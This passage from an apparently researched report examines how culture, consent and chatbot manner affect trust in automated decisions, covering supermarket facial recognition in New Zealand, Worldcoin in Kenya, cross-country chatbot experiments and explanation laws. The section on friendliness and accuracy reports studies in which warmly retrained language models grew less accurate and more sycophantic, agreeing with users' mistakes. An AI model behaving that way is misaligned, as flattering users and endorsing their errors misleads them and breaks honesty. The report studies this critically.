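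The Privacy Commissioner found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. Scanning everyone was highly intrusive, but safeguards such as deleting almost all the images within a minute reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level. The Commissioner's office also warned that the software might be biased against Māori and Pacific people because it came from overseas and lacked training data for New Zealand's population.

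A panel of Māori advisers consulted by the commissioner opposed any use of facial recognition in supermarkets. RNZ's *Facial recognition technology supported by big name retailers* (2025) reports that the panel objected to watching the whole population because of a small minority. It was also concerned that people need supermarkets to buy food, and two companies dominate the market, so anyone barred from a store has few alternatives. In *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Warner), a New Zealand privacy adviser adds that the panel feared disproportionate harm to Māori customers. Better accuracy might reduce that harm, but even a perfect system would still scan everyone and could still keep people out of one of the few places where they can buy food.

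This only partly resembles the case of the immigrants and their association, because shoppers never ticked a box. Many visited the stores, but people who need food might do so without agreeing to the cameras. Dynon (2025), in *Facial Recognition in Supermarkets*, writes that many New Zealanders remained uncomfortable with retailers' use of the technology. The commissioner had assembled the panel of experts. Māori had not elected it to decide for them, and it had no power to stop the trial.

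Individual shoppers had no right to refuse either, except by shopping elsewhere. New Zealand's law limits the purposes for which companies may collect data but does not generally require consent, as Warner points out. The Australian regulator, however, ruled in 2024 that the hardware chain Bunnings needed its customers' consent to scan their faces. Bunnings appealed, and Dino (2026), in *Privacy commissioner updates guidance on facial recognition technology in retail spaces*, reports new Australian guidance on consent and the exceptions to it. The two countries are culturally similar, so the difference in rulings probably reflects their laws more than their people's values.

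The technology has since spread. By June 2026, Bunnings was using it in 32 stores on New Zealand's North Island (Local Matters, *Facial recognition rollout reaches Mangawhai*, 2026). Woolworths, the other big supermarket group, told RNZ in December that it was running a trial in two Auckland stores (News Wire, *Woolworths trials facial recognition in Auckland supermarkets*, 2026). Shoppers who want to avoid the cameras now have even fewer alternatives, which strengthens the panel's objection.

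Māori have gained some recognition of their views, but no veto. A code on biometric data that came into force in November 2025 requires organisations to assess the cultural effects of biometric systems on Māori. The guidance for this assessment refers to tikanga and Māori control of data, but Watts and Kukutai note that it isn't legally binding. Kukutai sits on the panel that advised the Privacy Commissioner, so she writes as a participant. *Privacy Commissioner Urges Māori Voice in the Future of Data* (Tukaki, 2026) reports the commissioner's statement in July 2026 that protecting privacy must go together with recognising Māori perspectives on data.

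### Worldcoin in Kenya

In Kenya, the dispute was over whether individuals had really consented. Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency and digital identity project, scanned people's irises and faces with a device called the Orb and gave them tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, or $50. More than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the project's launch, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

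Kenya's data protection commissioner told the companies behind Worldcoin in June 2022 to restrict their processing of personal data, but they continued. In August 2023 the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, and four other organisations took the project to court. The companies argued that the organisations had no right to sue because none of the data was theirs, and that they should have complained to the commissioner first. The court rejected both arguments because only people whose own data is at stake can complain to the commissioner, while the constitution allows others to go to court in the public interest.

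In its ruling of May 2025, the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the court found the scanning unlawful on several grounds:

- Some of the companies had not registered with the commissioner, and none had carried out a proper assessment of the risks to people's data.
- People had not given valid consent. The tokens put pressure on them to agree, the companies told them too little about how they would use the data, and agents sometimes accepted the terms on their behalf.
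- The companies had sent data abroad without showing that they met the legal conditions for doing so.
- They had used the Orb without the technical approval that Kenya requires for communications equipment.

The judge prohibited the companies from collecting more data on this basis and gave them seven days to erase what they had, under the commissioner's supervision.

None of these grounds required a community's consent. The organisations sued in the public interest, but the rights they defended belonged to individuals. The court would presumably have ruled differently if the companies had registered, assessed the risks, explained the scheme properly and obtained free consent from each person, even without a community body's agreement.

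High enrolment in Worldcoin, like heavy use of a technology, was weak evidence of trust. The High Court of Kenya described the tokens as a way of "luring desperate and poor Kenyans". Amnesty International Kenya (2025) had accused the project of targeting vulnerable communities with a promise of financial inclusion. Someone who needs $50 may let a company scan her eyes without trusting it. If the same offer attracted fewer people in a richer country, the most likely reason would be that they needed the money less, rather than that their culture treated consent differently.

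### Legitimacy and trust

The New Zealand and Kenyan disputes show that some people demand legitimacy, which here means that whoever makes a decision has the right to make it. People can make this demand whatever they think of a system's performance. A Māori shopper might believe that facial recognition works perfectly and still deny that a supermarket has any right to scan her. She might also accept that a Māori organisation has the right to run a system but doubt that the system works.

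Disputes can't show how much trust would rise if a community consented. They become public because somebody objects, so the systems involved are not a fair sample of all systems. Most of those who speak in them are organisations and advisers, and the organisations' members may trust a system more or less than these speakers do. Nobody can observe how much Māori shoppers would have trusted the cameras if the panel had approved them. Approval might have reassured most of the shoppers, or many might have concluded that the panel had let them down.

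No experiment seems to have varied community consent to an automated decision system in more than one country. Large comparative surveys do not fill this gap. Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024), in *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, assume that governments need citizens' consent to use algorithms widely. They asked 17,000 people in 16 mostly rich countries which of eight reasons for government use of algorithms they supported. The share who supported most of the reasons ranged from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. But the survey measured consent as public opinion and did not ask whether people would feel differently if a body that represented them had agreed.

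### History and culture

Communities might insist on consent because of their values or because of how others have treated them, and Māori have both reasons. Watts and Kukutai describe a collective idea of privacy rooted in tikanga and a long history of surveillance of Māori, including recent cases of police photographing young people without authority. They present control over data as a way to prevent it from being colonised as Māori land was. In a survey they cite, 59% of Māori were concerned about individual privacy, compared with 51% of the general public, and Māori were also more worried about facial recognition. Either Māori values or past treatment could explain these results.

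Evidence from other groups suggests that history matters. Black people in the UK are more concerned than the general public about police use of facial recognition, as the Ada Lovelace Institute found, and nothing in that result depends on a tradition of collective control over data. Sidhu and colleagues cite an American survey in which Black people were more critical of one kind of score and less critical of another:

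| | White Americans | Black Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Think algorithmic personal finance scores are fair | 25% | 45% |
| Think algorithmic criminal risk scores are unfair | 49% | 61% |

A general cultural attitude to algorithms cannot easily explain why the two groups swap places. Different experiences of the criminal justice system can explain the second row, though not necessarily the first. Mistreatment by officials can also increase support for automated systems. Sidhu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Black Americans supported automated red-light cameras more than white Americans did after researchers drew attention to the racial make-up of the local police.

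History is a weaker explanation for why some information should stay restricted no matter who holds it. Watts and Kukutai want extra protection for data about dead people, whom New Zealand's privacy law mostly does not cover. They also point out that tohunga, the traditional experts who guarded sacred knowledge, kept some of it from outsiders. Past abuse by the police or the state does not explain these rules, because they would apply to a harmless outsider too. For Māori, the likeliest answer is therefore that history explains much of the distrust of particular operators and culture helps to explain which data the community wants to control.

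Researchers could test this by asking Māori participants about the same system under a Māori operator and under a government agency, with and without the community's consent. If the demand for consent comes only from past mistreatment, consent should matter much less when the operator is Māori. If it comes from tikanga, people should still expect a Māori operator to ask before using whakapapa, but might not care whether it asks before using their shopping records.

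## Humanlike and friendly behaviour

Many people now deal with automated systems through a chatbot, and how human and friendly it seems may affect how much they trust the system behind it. Suppose two versions of a bank's chatbot both tell an applicant that her score of 560 is too low for a loan. The first says nothing more, while the second calls itself Alex, says it is sorry and asks how she is coping.

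### Why manner might earn trust

According to one theory in social psychology, people judge others mainly on warmth (whether they mean well) and competence (whether they can do what they intend). People seem to judge chatbots similarly. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites research in which warmth influenced trust in AI more than competence did. In Lee and See's terms, a friendly manner is evidence of purpose, because it suggests the system is on the user's side.

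Friendly behaviour is poor evidence that an automated system is trustworthy, because a bank can make a chatbot friendly with a short written instruction, whatever the software behind it does. Explanations, track records, endorsements and consent can also mislead people, but a bank usually has to do more to obtain them.

### Friendliness and accuracy

A friendly chatbot may be less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) retrained five of the language models that power chatbots on conversations rewritten to sound warmer. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, and 11.9 points more often when the user sounded sad. They were also more likely to agree with users' mistakes. Retraining three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same conversations did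 much less harm, with error rates changing by anything from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause of lost accuracy. They retrained three models on a larger set of conversations, and accuracy often fell even when they didn't change the tone. One model's score on a trivia test dropped from 49% to 35% after this neutral retraining, but only to 44% after warm retraining. They attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions. When they instructed models to be warm without retraining them, one model's trivia score fell from 73% to 62%, while another's score on a maths test rose from 39% to 65%. Whichever explanation is right, users can't tell from a chatbot's tone whether its answer is correct.

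A chatbot's tone may influence people. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information, participants agreed more with a warm chatbot, but the increase was statistically significant only when its answer was wrong. Warmth did not affect whether they checked the answer. Only seven participants mentioned warmth afterwards. *The Decision to Verify* treats this as a sign that warmth influenced the others without their noticing, but they may have noticed it and not thought it worth mentioning.

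### Control and connection

A humanlike or friendly manner may affect trust differently across cultures. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) draw on research suggesting that European Americans tend to see themselves as separate from their surroundings and in control of them, while Chinese people tend to see themselves as connected to their surroundings and open to their influence. The same research suggests that African Americans combine the two views. The researchers therefore expected European Americans to care most about controlling AI and Chinese people to care most about feeling connected to it.

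The survey covered 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 people in China. Each participant read about one of six imaginary systems, such as one that manages a home or monitors endangered animals, then rated the importance of control and connection from 1 to 5. Participants also chose between pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. The percentages below are calculated from the published averages.

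| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want AI to have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Want AI to have autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Want AI to behave differently in different situations | 33% | 40% | 89% |

The Chinese participants rated connection higher but control lower, so a general habit of giving high ratings can't explain this pattern. The Chinese group was younger and had more men, but the differences remained after Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI.

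However, none of the questions was about trust, and none of the six systems decided whether to grant a loan or a benefit. A person who would like a home assistant to have feelings may not want a credit-scoring system to have them. The researchers also don't know whether these preferences predict what people do when they use AI.

### How human a chatbot seems in ten countries

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had people talk to a real chatbot. Their first study recruited 1,100 people in ten countries, with 200 in the United States and 100 in each of the others. Each person spent about four minutes discussing everyday topics such as food, in their own language, with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, and its instructions prevented it from claiming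 to be human.

Almost 68% of respondents still rated the chatbot somewhat or completely humanlike, and 75% rated it as conscious. When they described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, about 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 22% the speed of the replies, while fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People who have never thought about whether a chatbot is conscious may call it conscious when a questionnaire suggests the word.

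The average rating for humanlikeness was 3.98 out of 5 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States and Germany are usually classed as dignity cultures, and Japan and South Korea as face cultures. All four are rich, so wealth or experience with technology may explain the gap better than either classification. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that ratings tended to be higher in countries culturally further from the United States, but with only ten countries the correlation was not significant.

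### Making the chatbot more humanlike

The first study measured how human a single chatbot seemed. To find out whether a more humanlike manner earns more trust, the researchers ran an experiment with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. They varied two aspects of the chatbot:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike design | A robot emoji and quick, uniform replies in a neutral tone | A human emoji, a name such as Alex and informal replies that vary in speed and length |
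| Sociability | Factual and focused on the task | Warm and empathetic, with follow-up questions and a personality that adapts to the user |

This gives four versions, and about 100 people in each country used each one. All four ran on the same GPT-4o model, so their differences came from instructions and presentation.

Afterwards, participants played a trust game with the chatbot, starting with 100 points worth real money. Any points they passed to the chatbot were tripled. Someone who passed 40 points would finish with 120 if the chatbot returned half of the tripled amount, or 60 if it returned nothing.

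On a five-point scale, people rated the chatbot that was high on both aspects 0.39 points more humanlike than the one that was low on both. They also sent it more messages (a difference of 0.25 standard deviations), but they passed the two chatbots almost exactly the same number of points (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations). A further test ruled out an average effect larger than a fifth of a standard deviation in either direction, which is strong evidence that the friendlier manner made little or no difference to how much people risked across the six countries together.

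The game's instructions may have contributed to this result. The researchers told participants that nobody knew how the AI made its decisions and that it aimed to maximise its own points. Anyone who believed this had good reason to pass nothing, however pleasant the conversation had been. The game therefore tested whether friendliness could overcome a warning about the chatbot's motives, not whether people would believe its explanation of why a bank had rejected them.

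Self-reported trust did not rise significantly on average either, so the warning is probably not the whole explanation. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust depends on whether people think an AI is capable and shares their goals. The humanlike versions did not change participants' ratings of the AI's competence or intelligence.

The result also suggests that companies can't judge what earns trust by asking people what they like. In the first study, 76% of participants said they would prefer a chatbot more humanlike than the one they had used.

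### Brazil and Japan

An average near zero could hide opposite effects in different countries. In Brazil, humanlike versions increased self-reported trust, and people were more inclined to use the chatbot again and to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with humanlike design but low sociability reduced self-reported trust, and people were less inclined to use it again or see it as a friend. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of humanlike design are "culturally contingent" and that AI governance should adapt to culture.

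That conclusion goes further than their data. With 100 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects (about 0.4 standard deviations) within a country. The researchers call the country results exploratory and say these results do not support definitive conclusions about particular countries. They wrote their analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem.

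Chance could have produced some of the country results. In each of six countries, the researchers compared three versions with the least humanlike one on six outcomes, for a total of 108 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of these would look significant even if a humanlike manner had no effect anywhere. Several results in Brazil point the same way, which makes chance a little less likely, but they come from the same people, so an unusually enthusiastic group could explain them all.

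The researchers also estimated the effects separately for each country but did not report a direct test of whether the effect differed between Brazil and Japan. The margin of error for such a difference would be about 0.4 standard deviations. They would need about 350 people per version in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

Another problem is that the version that was high on both aspects seemed significantly more humanlike in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. If Japanese participants did not find the chatbot more human, its humanness can hardly explain why they trusted it less. They may have disliked something more specific, such as slower replies or an informal tone that sounds ruder in Japanese than in English.

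Even a confirmed difference between Brazil and Japan would not show that culture caused it, since the countries also differ in wealth and experience with technology. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues note that Japanese customs such as funerals for robot dogs suggest an openness to humanlike machines. To explain the opposite result, they propose that familiarity with such machines has raised Japanese people's expectations. Some account of Japanese culture could therefore have explained either result.

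Their finding that humanlike design does not always increase trust is much better supported. It is also convenient for Google, which sells chatbots and employs three of the four researchers, although they say the company had no role in the study's design or analysis.

### Chatbots for emotional support

A chatbot's manner might matter more when people turn to it for comfort than when they chat with it about food. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who had used AI for emotional support. The study estimated how closely trust was linked to each of four perceived qualities of the chatbot, adjusting for the other three. One of these qualities was humanlikeness, which included empathy.

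| Link with trust | UK and US | Italy and Spain | France, Germany and the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlikeness | 0.30 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.14 |
| Privacy | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Personalisation | 0.12 (not significant) | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| Bias | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.33 | 0.03 (not significant) |

Humanlikeness was closely linked to trust in the two English-speaking countries but hardly at all in southern Europe. In every region, trust was more closely linked to privacy than to humanlikeness. The questionnaire passed a test of metric invariance, so the regional gap is less likely to be due to people interpreting the questions differently.

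Links like these are weaker evidence than an experiment because nobody changed the chatbots. The researchers assumed that humanlikeness leads to trust, but people may describe a chatbot as humanlike because they already trust it. A user who felt better after a conversation might also rate the chatbot highly on both. In either case, the survey would show a strong link even if making the chatbot more humanlike did nothing for trust. In the six-country experiment, where the researchers changed the chatbot, a more humanlike version did not earn more trust on average.

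The adjustment could also hide part of an effect, as it could in the survey of public services in Estonia, Germany and Sweden. If a warm manner makes southern Europeans feel that a conversation is private, the resulting trust appears in the model as an effect of privacy.

The regional samples differ in other ways too. Among people who passed the quality checks, 59% in the United Kingdom had used AI for emotional support, compared with 20% in France, so the French users may be a more unusual group. Users aged 45 and over made up 18% of the British and American sample and 42% of the Italian and Spanish one. In that age group, humanlikeness had almost no link with trust. But by a rough calculation, age explains only about 0.04 of the 0.26 gap between the two regions.

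Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that people in English-speaking countries respond socially to machines because they are comfortable with uncertainty. This is possible, but the survey did not test it. All seven countries surveyed are also Western, so the results cannot show how people in Brazil or Japan would respond.

### Robots and local manners

Earlier experiments with robots studied whether a machine's manner matches local habits, rather than how human it seems. A robot can recommend an option directly, or indirectly by only mentioning the option's advantages. Rau, Li and Li (2009) found that Chinese participants accepted indirect recommendations more readily than German participants did. In *When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010), Chinese and American participants made decisions with a robot's help. They changed their decisions more when the robot used the style normal in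 their own culture, which was indirect for the Chinese participants and direct for the Americans.

The Chinese participants also had more negative attitudes to robots and relied less on the robot's advice overall. The robot's style affected the two groups differently. If this holds for modern chatbots, a company could gain more by adapting a chatbot's manner to local habits than by making it friendlier everywhere.

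The effects of small talk may also vary between countries. In *Culture, Errors, and Rapport-building Dialogue in Social Agents*, Lucas, Boberg and colleagues (2018) analysed results from 198 people in the United States and Japan. A small robot, secretly controlled by a human operator, tried to influence how they ranked items for surviving on the moon and then artworks to save from a fire. Between the two tasks, some participants chatted with the robot about subjects such as music and holidays. Others answered the same questions from a separate voice that shared nothing about itself. During the second task, the robot made frequent conversational mistakes with some people in each group, such as answering the wrong question.

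The mistakes reduced the robot's influence only among Americans who had chatted with it first and Japanese participants who had not. The difference between the two countries just missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), and each of the eight groups had only about 25 people.

The result might help explain the later one from Japan, where trust fell for a chatbot with humanlike design but low sociability. Perhaps Japanese users dislike a chatbot that seems human but makes no small talk. However, both findings are uncertain, and it is easy to fit an explanation to them after the fact. A larger experiment in Japan could test this explanation by adding small talk to a humanlike chatbot and to a plainly mechanical one. If the explanation is right, small talk should raise trust in the humanlike chatbot more than in the mechanical one.

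## What the differences mean for systems used worldwide

A company that sells the same software in dozens of countries has to decide whether people everywhere should get the same explanations, accuracy figures and endorsements. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues want designers and governments to abandon "one-size-fits-all approaches", partly because a humanlike chatbot seemed to earn trust in Brazil and lose it in Japan. The general argument for local adaptation goes like this:

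1. The effects of sources of trust differ between populations.
2. The differences are stable, and researchers know them well enough for companies to act on them.
3. Adapting to the differences makes trust better calibrated.
4. Therefore, companies should adapt the systems they sell worldwide.

### Whether the differences are real and lasting

The main objection to the claim that effects differ between countries is that hardly anyone has measured them in more than one. Most of the known differences are in the level of trust. Supporters of adaptation can reply that selling one design everywhere assumes the effects are the same everywhere, which is also untested. A few experiments have also found a difference, such as the one in which consulting staff raised their commitment more in the United States than in China. The claim is therefore plausible, but a company can't use it to predict which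 countries differ or in which direction.

Few studies can supply that detail. Peters and Carman could identify where participants came from in 107 studies of AI explanations, and 82 of those studies covered only one country or region.

Broader surveys can also mislead a company that takes them literally. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed written survey responses from 1,500 people in 75 countries about how an AI language model should behave. People in Germanic Europe were 21 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to ask for prudence, such as admitting uncertainty. Latin Americans were 13 points less likely to ask for truthfulness. A company that adapted to both results would make its chatbot more cautious in Germanic Europe and less careful about facts in Latin America.

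The second change would be a mistake, because people often don't mention what they take for granted. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale make this point, and say they looked for regional patterns without any prior hypotheses. Their participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, few of them from the Global South.

Nobody knows how long such differences last. The Brazilian and Japanese results come from a single short chat with a 2024 model, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues say only longer studies could show whether the effects persist. If the institutional account is right, the effect of an explanation could change when a country reforms its courts or its people gain experience with software.

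Companies can answer that they have to choose some design now and can correct it later. That is a good defence of small changes, such as showing the accuracy figures before the explanation in one country and after it in another, but a poor one for leaving out the explanation. A person denied a home loan because of a mistake in her data may not get the home even if the company adds one later.

### Whether adapting improves calibration

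The claim about calibration is the weakest part of the argument. Suppose doctors in one country follow software because it seems official, much as the Taiwanese students may have accepted routes without seeing the reason for them. A company might conclude that these doctors don't need explanations and leave explanations out of the software.

The table uses invented numbers to show what could happen. The software gives each of 1,000 patients a yes-or-no diagnosis, and 900 of the diagnoses are correct.

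| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that doctors follow | 855 of 900 | 846 of 900 |
| Wrong advice that doctors follow | 95 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| All advice that doctors follow | 950 | 896 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 140 | 104 |

A doctor who rejects the software's yes-or-no diagnosis chooses the opposite one, so the final diagnosis is wrong when the doctor follows wrong advice or rejects right advice. Leaving out the explanation increases use of the software but adds 36 wrong diagnoses. A company that measured only use of the software, or only doctors' stated trust in it, would think the change had worked.

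Supporters of adaptation could object that explanations don't always protect people. An explanation that only makes advice sound more convincing might lead doctors to follow more wrong advice. When software is as dependable as the Taiwanese students' route planner, explanations also take time to read and prevent few mistakes.

Both points are correct, but they depend on facts about the system and the explanation, which a company can't learn from how readily people in a country accept advice on average. A company can also rarely be sure that its software works as well in every hospital as it did in the laboratory.

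Some adaptations can't reflect a difference in quality. The humanlike chatbots that Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested, for example, ran on the same model as the others. If a friendlier manner did raise trust in Brazil, that would improve calibration only if Brazilians had trusted the chatbot too little to begin with, and the experiment did not test whether they had.

People's choices are an unreliable guide to quality too. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study, 49% of participants asked for truthfulness, making it the most common request. But when the researchers checked facts in 50 of their conversations with chatbots, they found two people who had picked the answer with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but a company that gave people what they picked would have rewarded the errors.

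These objections don't refute a more modest claim, that companies could adapt the form of an explanation so that people in every country are equally good at telling right advice from wrong. Companies would need to measure in each country how much people trust a good system and a bad one, with and without the explanation. A source of trust improves resolution if it widens the gap between trust in the two systems.

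No multi-country experiment seems to have made all four measurements on the same tool. Chien and colleagues came close, but they varied reliability in one tool, the target finder, and the visibility of reasons in another, the route planner.

### Persuasion and entitlement

Even if adaptation improved calibration, that alone would not mean companies should always adapt, because evidence about what affects trust can't settle what companies owe people morally and legally. A friendly tone may persuade people, for example, but they have no right to one. They can also have a right to something that makes them less trusting. An applicant who learns that she lost points for moving house may trust her credit score less, but she needs that information to dispute it.

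Suppose 90% of people in a country would accept a loan decision without reasons. The other 10% would still want reasons, and some of the 90% would need them if their data turned out to be wrong. Anyone can skip an explanation they don't want, but the majority's preferences don't justify a company withholding it from everyone.

Low demand can also result from past treatment. The American grading experiment suggested that people who don't expect a say mind less when they don't get one. If companies gave the fewest reasons in countries where people expected the fewest, those expectations might never rise.

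Making a right to an explanation a worldwide standard would not force anyone to want an explanation, though a critic could object that the right is a Western idea and that the standard would impose Western values. China, Brazil and South Korea have written versions of the right into their own laws, but those laws are only weak evidence of shared values, since many lawmakers have used European data protection law as a model.

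The critic has a stronger case against a standard that includes only individual rights, because some communities want to refuse a system as a group. Giving every member an explanation does not let them do that.

### When two countries overlap

Adapting to a country's average can also misjudge many of its people. Suppose researchers measure how much people want an explanation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average is 60 in country A and 50 in country B, and scores in both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. People who score above 55 want explanations shown automatically, and the rest would rather not.

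A company that looked only at the averages might show explanations in country A and hide them in country B:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60 | 50 |
| Want an explanation | 60% | 40% |
| Misjudged if the company goes by country | 40% | 40% |
| Misjudged if everyone gets an explanation | 40% | 60% |

The two curves overlap by 80%. If researchers picked one person at random from each country, the person from country B would want an explanation more than the person from country A 36% of the time. Choosing a version by country therefore gives two in five people the wrong one, even though the countries do differ.

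Deciding by country whether to show an explanation still misjudges fewer people than showing one to everyone (40% against 50% if the countries have equal populations). However, failing to show an explanation to someone who wants it is the more serious mistake, because that person may be unable to correct an error, while someone who gets an unwanted explanation can skip it.

Each unwanted explanation can be counted as a harm of 1, and each missing one as a harm of k. For every 100 people in each country, deciding by country whether to give explanations causes a harm of 40 + 40k, and giving everyone an explanation causes a harm of 40 + 60 = 100. Giving everyone an explanation is better whenever k is more than 1.5. If a missing explanation is ten times as bad as an unwanted one, deciding by country causes a harm of 440, more than four times the harm of giving everyone an explanation.

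Peters and Carman warn that labels such as "individualist" and "collectivist" can stereotype people in the same way. They suggest that researchers record each participant's nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language and values, then see which of these best predicts how people respond to an explanation. This would also help with migrants, because a setting based on location would treat them like their new neighbours. But if home language turned out to be the best predictor, a company that hid explanations from speakers of one language could be discriminating against them.

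### What laws already require

Several laws give people information about automated decisions whether or not it makes them more trusting. The table compares five provisions.

| Provision | Which decisions | What people can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Articles 15 and 22 | Decisions by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, a human to step in, and a chance to contest the decision | May 2018 |
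| EU's AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk systems, even if a human makes them | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | August 2026 |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decisions with a major impact on a person's rights and interests | An explanation, and the right to refuse a decision by software alone | November 2021 |
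| Brazil's General Data Protection Law, Article 20 | Decisions by software alone that affect a person's interests | A review, and clear information about the criteria and procedures | September 2020 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Articles 3 and 34 | Results of AI, with extra duties for "high-impact" uses such as loan screening and health care | An explanation of the main criteria, as far as is technically possible | January 2026 |

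These rights are weaker in practice than they may appear in the table. In Brazil, a company can withhold information to protect trade secrets, though the regulator may then audit the system for discrimination. The review of an automated decision need not involve a human, because the president vetoed that requirement in 2019. The South Korean government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

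The European and Brazilian rules cover decisions made by software alone, so a bank might try to avoid them by having an employee sign off on every score. The EU's top court limited this tactic in the SCHUFA case, ruling that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further because it covers any decision taken "on the basis of the output" of a listed system, such as a credit-scoring system. It doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, and it applies only if the person affected thinks the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

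Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but a recent reform has left its practical effect unclear. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems, but not Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. For systems such as credit scores, these rules apply only from 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that its score isn't legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 does not yet bind it. A customer could reply that the law already lists credit scoring by name.

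The same reform may exempt many existing systems for much longer. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, the AI Act will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means a bank could keep using an older scoring system indefinitely without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

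The GDPR may change too. The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped that proposal. The existing article remains in force while negotiations on the wider package continue. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide by the consultancy usd, puts the expected agreement in the first half of 2027.

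### Selling a diagnostic tool in forty countries

Some software looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays and advises a doctor, who makes the diagnosis. The European provisions may give patients little right to an explanation in this case. Article 86 covers systems that the AI Act lists by use, but most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device, a separate category. The GDPR and Brazilian rights may not apply either if the doctor really makes the decision. South Korea's law, however, counts medical devices as high-impact. Other rules on medical devices and patients' consent may add duties, but a company that gave explanations only where these five provisions required them would leave many patients without an explanation.

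The company has four main options. The simplest is to use one standard everywhere, with the same marked image, accuracy figures and warnings for every doctor. This is cheap to build and easy to inspect, and nobody gets less protection because of where they live. The drawback is that the standard will suit the people the company tested it on, who may all come from a few rich countries.

The same accuracy figures can mislead when a disease is more common in some places than in others. Suppose the tool detects 90% of people who have tuberculosis and correctly clears 90% of those who don't. In a clinic where 10 of every 100 people scanned have the disease, half of the tool's alarms are right. In a clinic where only 1 in 100 has it, about one alarm in twelve is right. The claim "90% accurate" is true in both clinics, but doctors in the second should trust an alarm much less. This is a strong reason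 to adapt the information to each place, regardless of cultural differences.

Alternatively, the company could set a common minimum and allow local additions. The minimum might be a mark showing what the tool reacted to, an error rate for local patients, a doctor who can overrule the tool, and an explanation for any patient who asks. Local offices could add more detail or a statement that the health ministry has approved the tool, but could not remove anything from the minimum. This option requires research in every country. An addition can also weaken the minimum, for instance if doctors stop looking at the mark once they see the ministry's approval.

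The third option is to let users choose, instead of guessing what they want from their nationality. People often want opposite things. Of the 229 people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study who mentioned humanlike behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% rejected it. The study also describes a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", which lets people adjust a system as long as they follow certain community rules. But the tool's user is the doctor, who might be busy and switch off the explanation that would have protected the patient. Many people also never change their settings, so the company would still have to choose a good default.

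Finally, local institutions, such as health ministries, hospital committees or Indigenous health organisations, could approve or refuse the tool. Only this option lets a community refuse as a group. However, forty separate reviews would take time. If the tool would find 200 extra cases a month in one country, a six-month review there would delay 1,200 diagnoses. An institution may also favour a domestic company or ignore a minority, and a poor country may lack the experts to judge the software.

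The common minimum is the best basis for this tool because it protects people without requiring the company to know what each population wants. The other options can supplement it. Doctors could choose how much extra detail they see, and local institutions could refuse the tool or demand more.

### What to test before launch

The company should first measure the tool's accuracy on patients and scanners in each country, since all the other tests depend on it. It should then test whether doctors can spot the tool's mistakes. Researchers could give doctors X-rays with known answers, include some wrong advice, and show the explanation to a randomly chosen half of the doctors. They should measure separately how often doctors follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, because a single usage figure would hide the harm in the earlier example.

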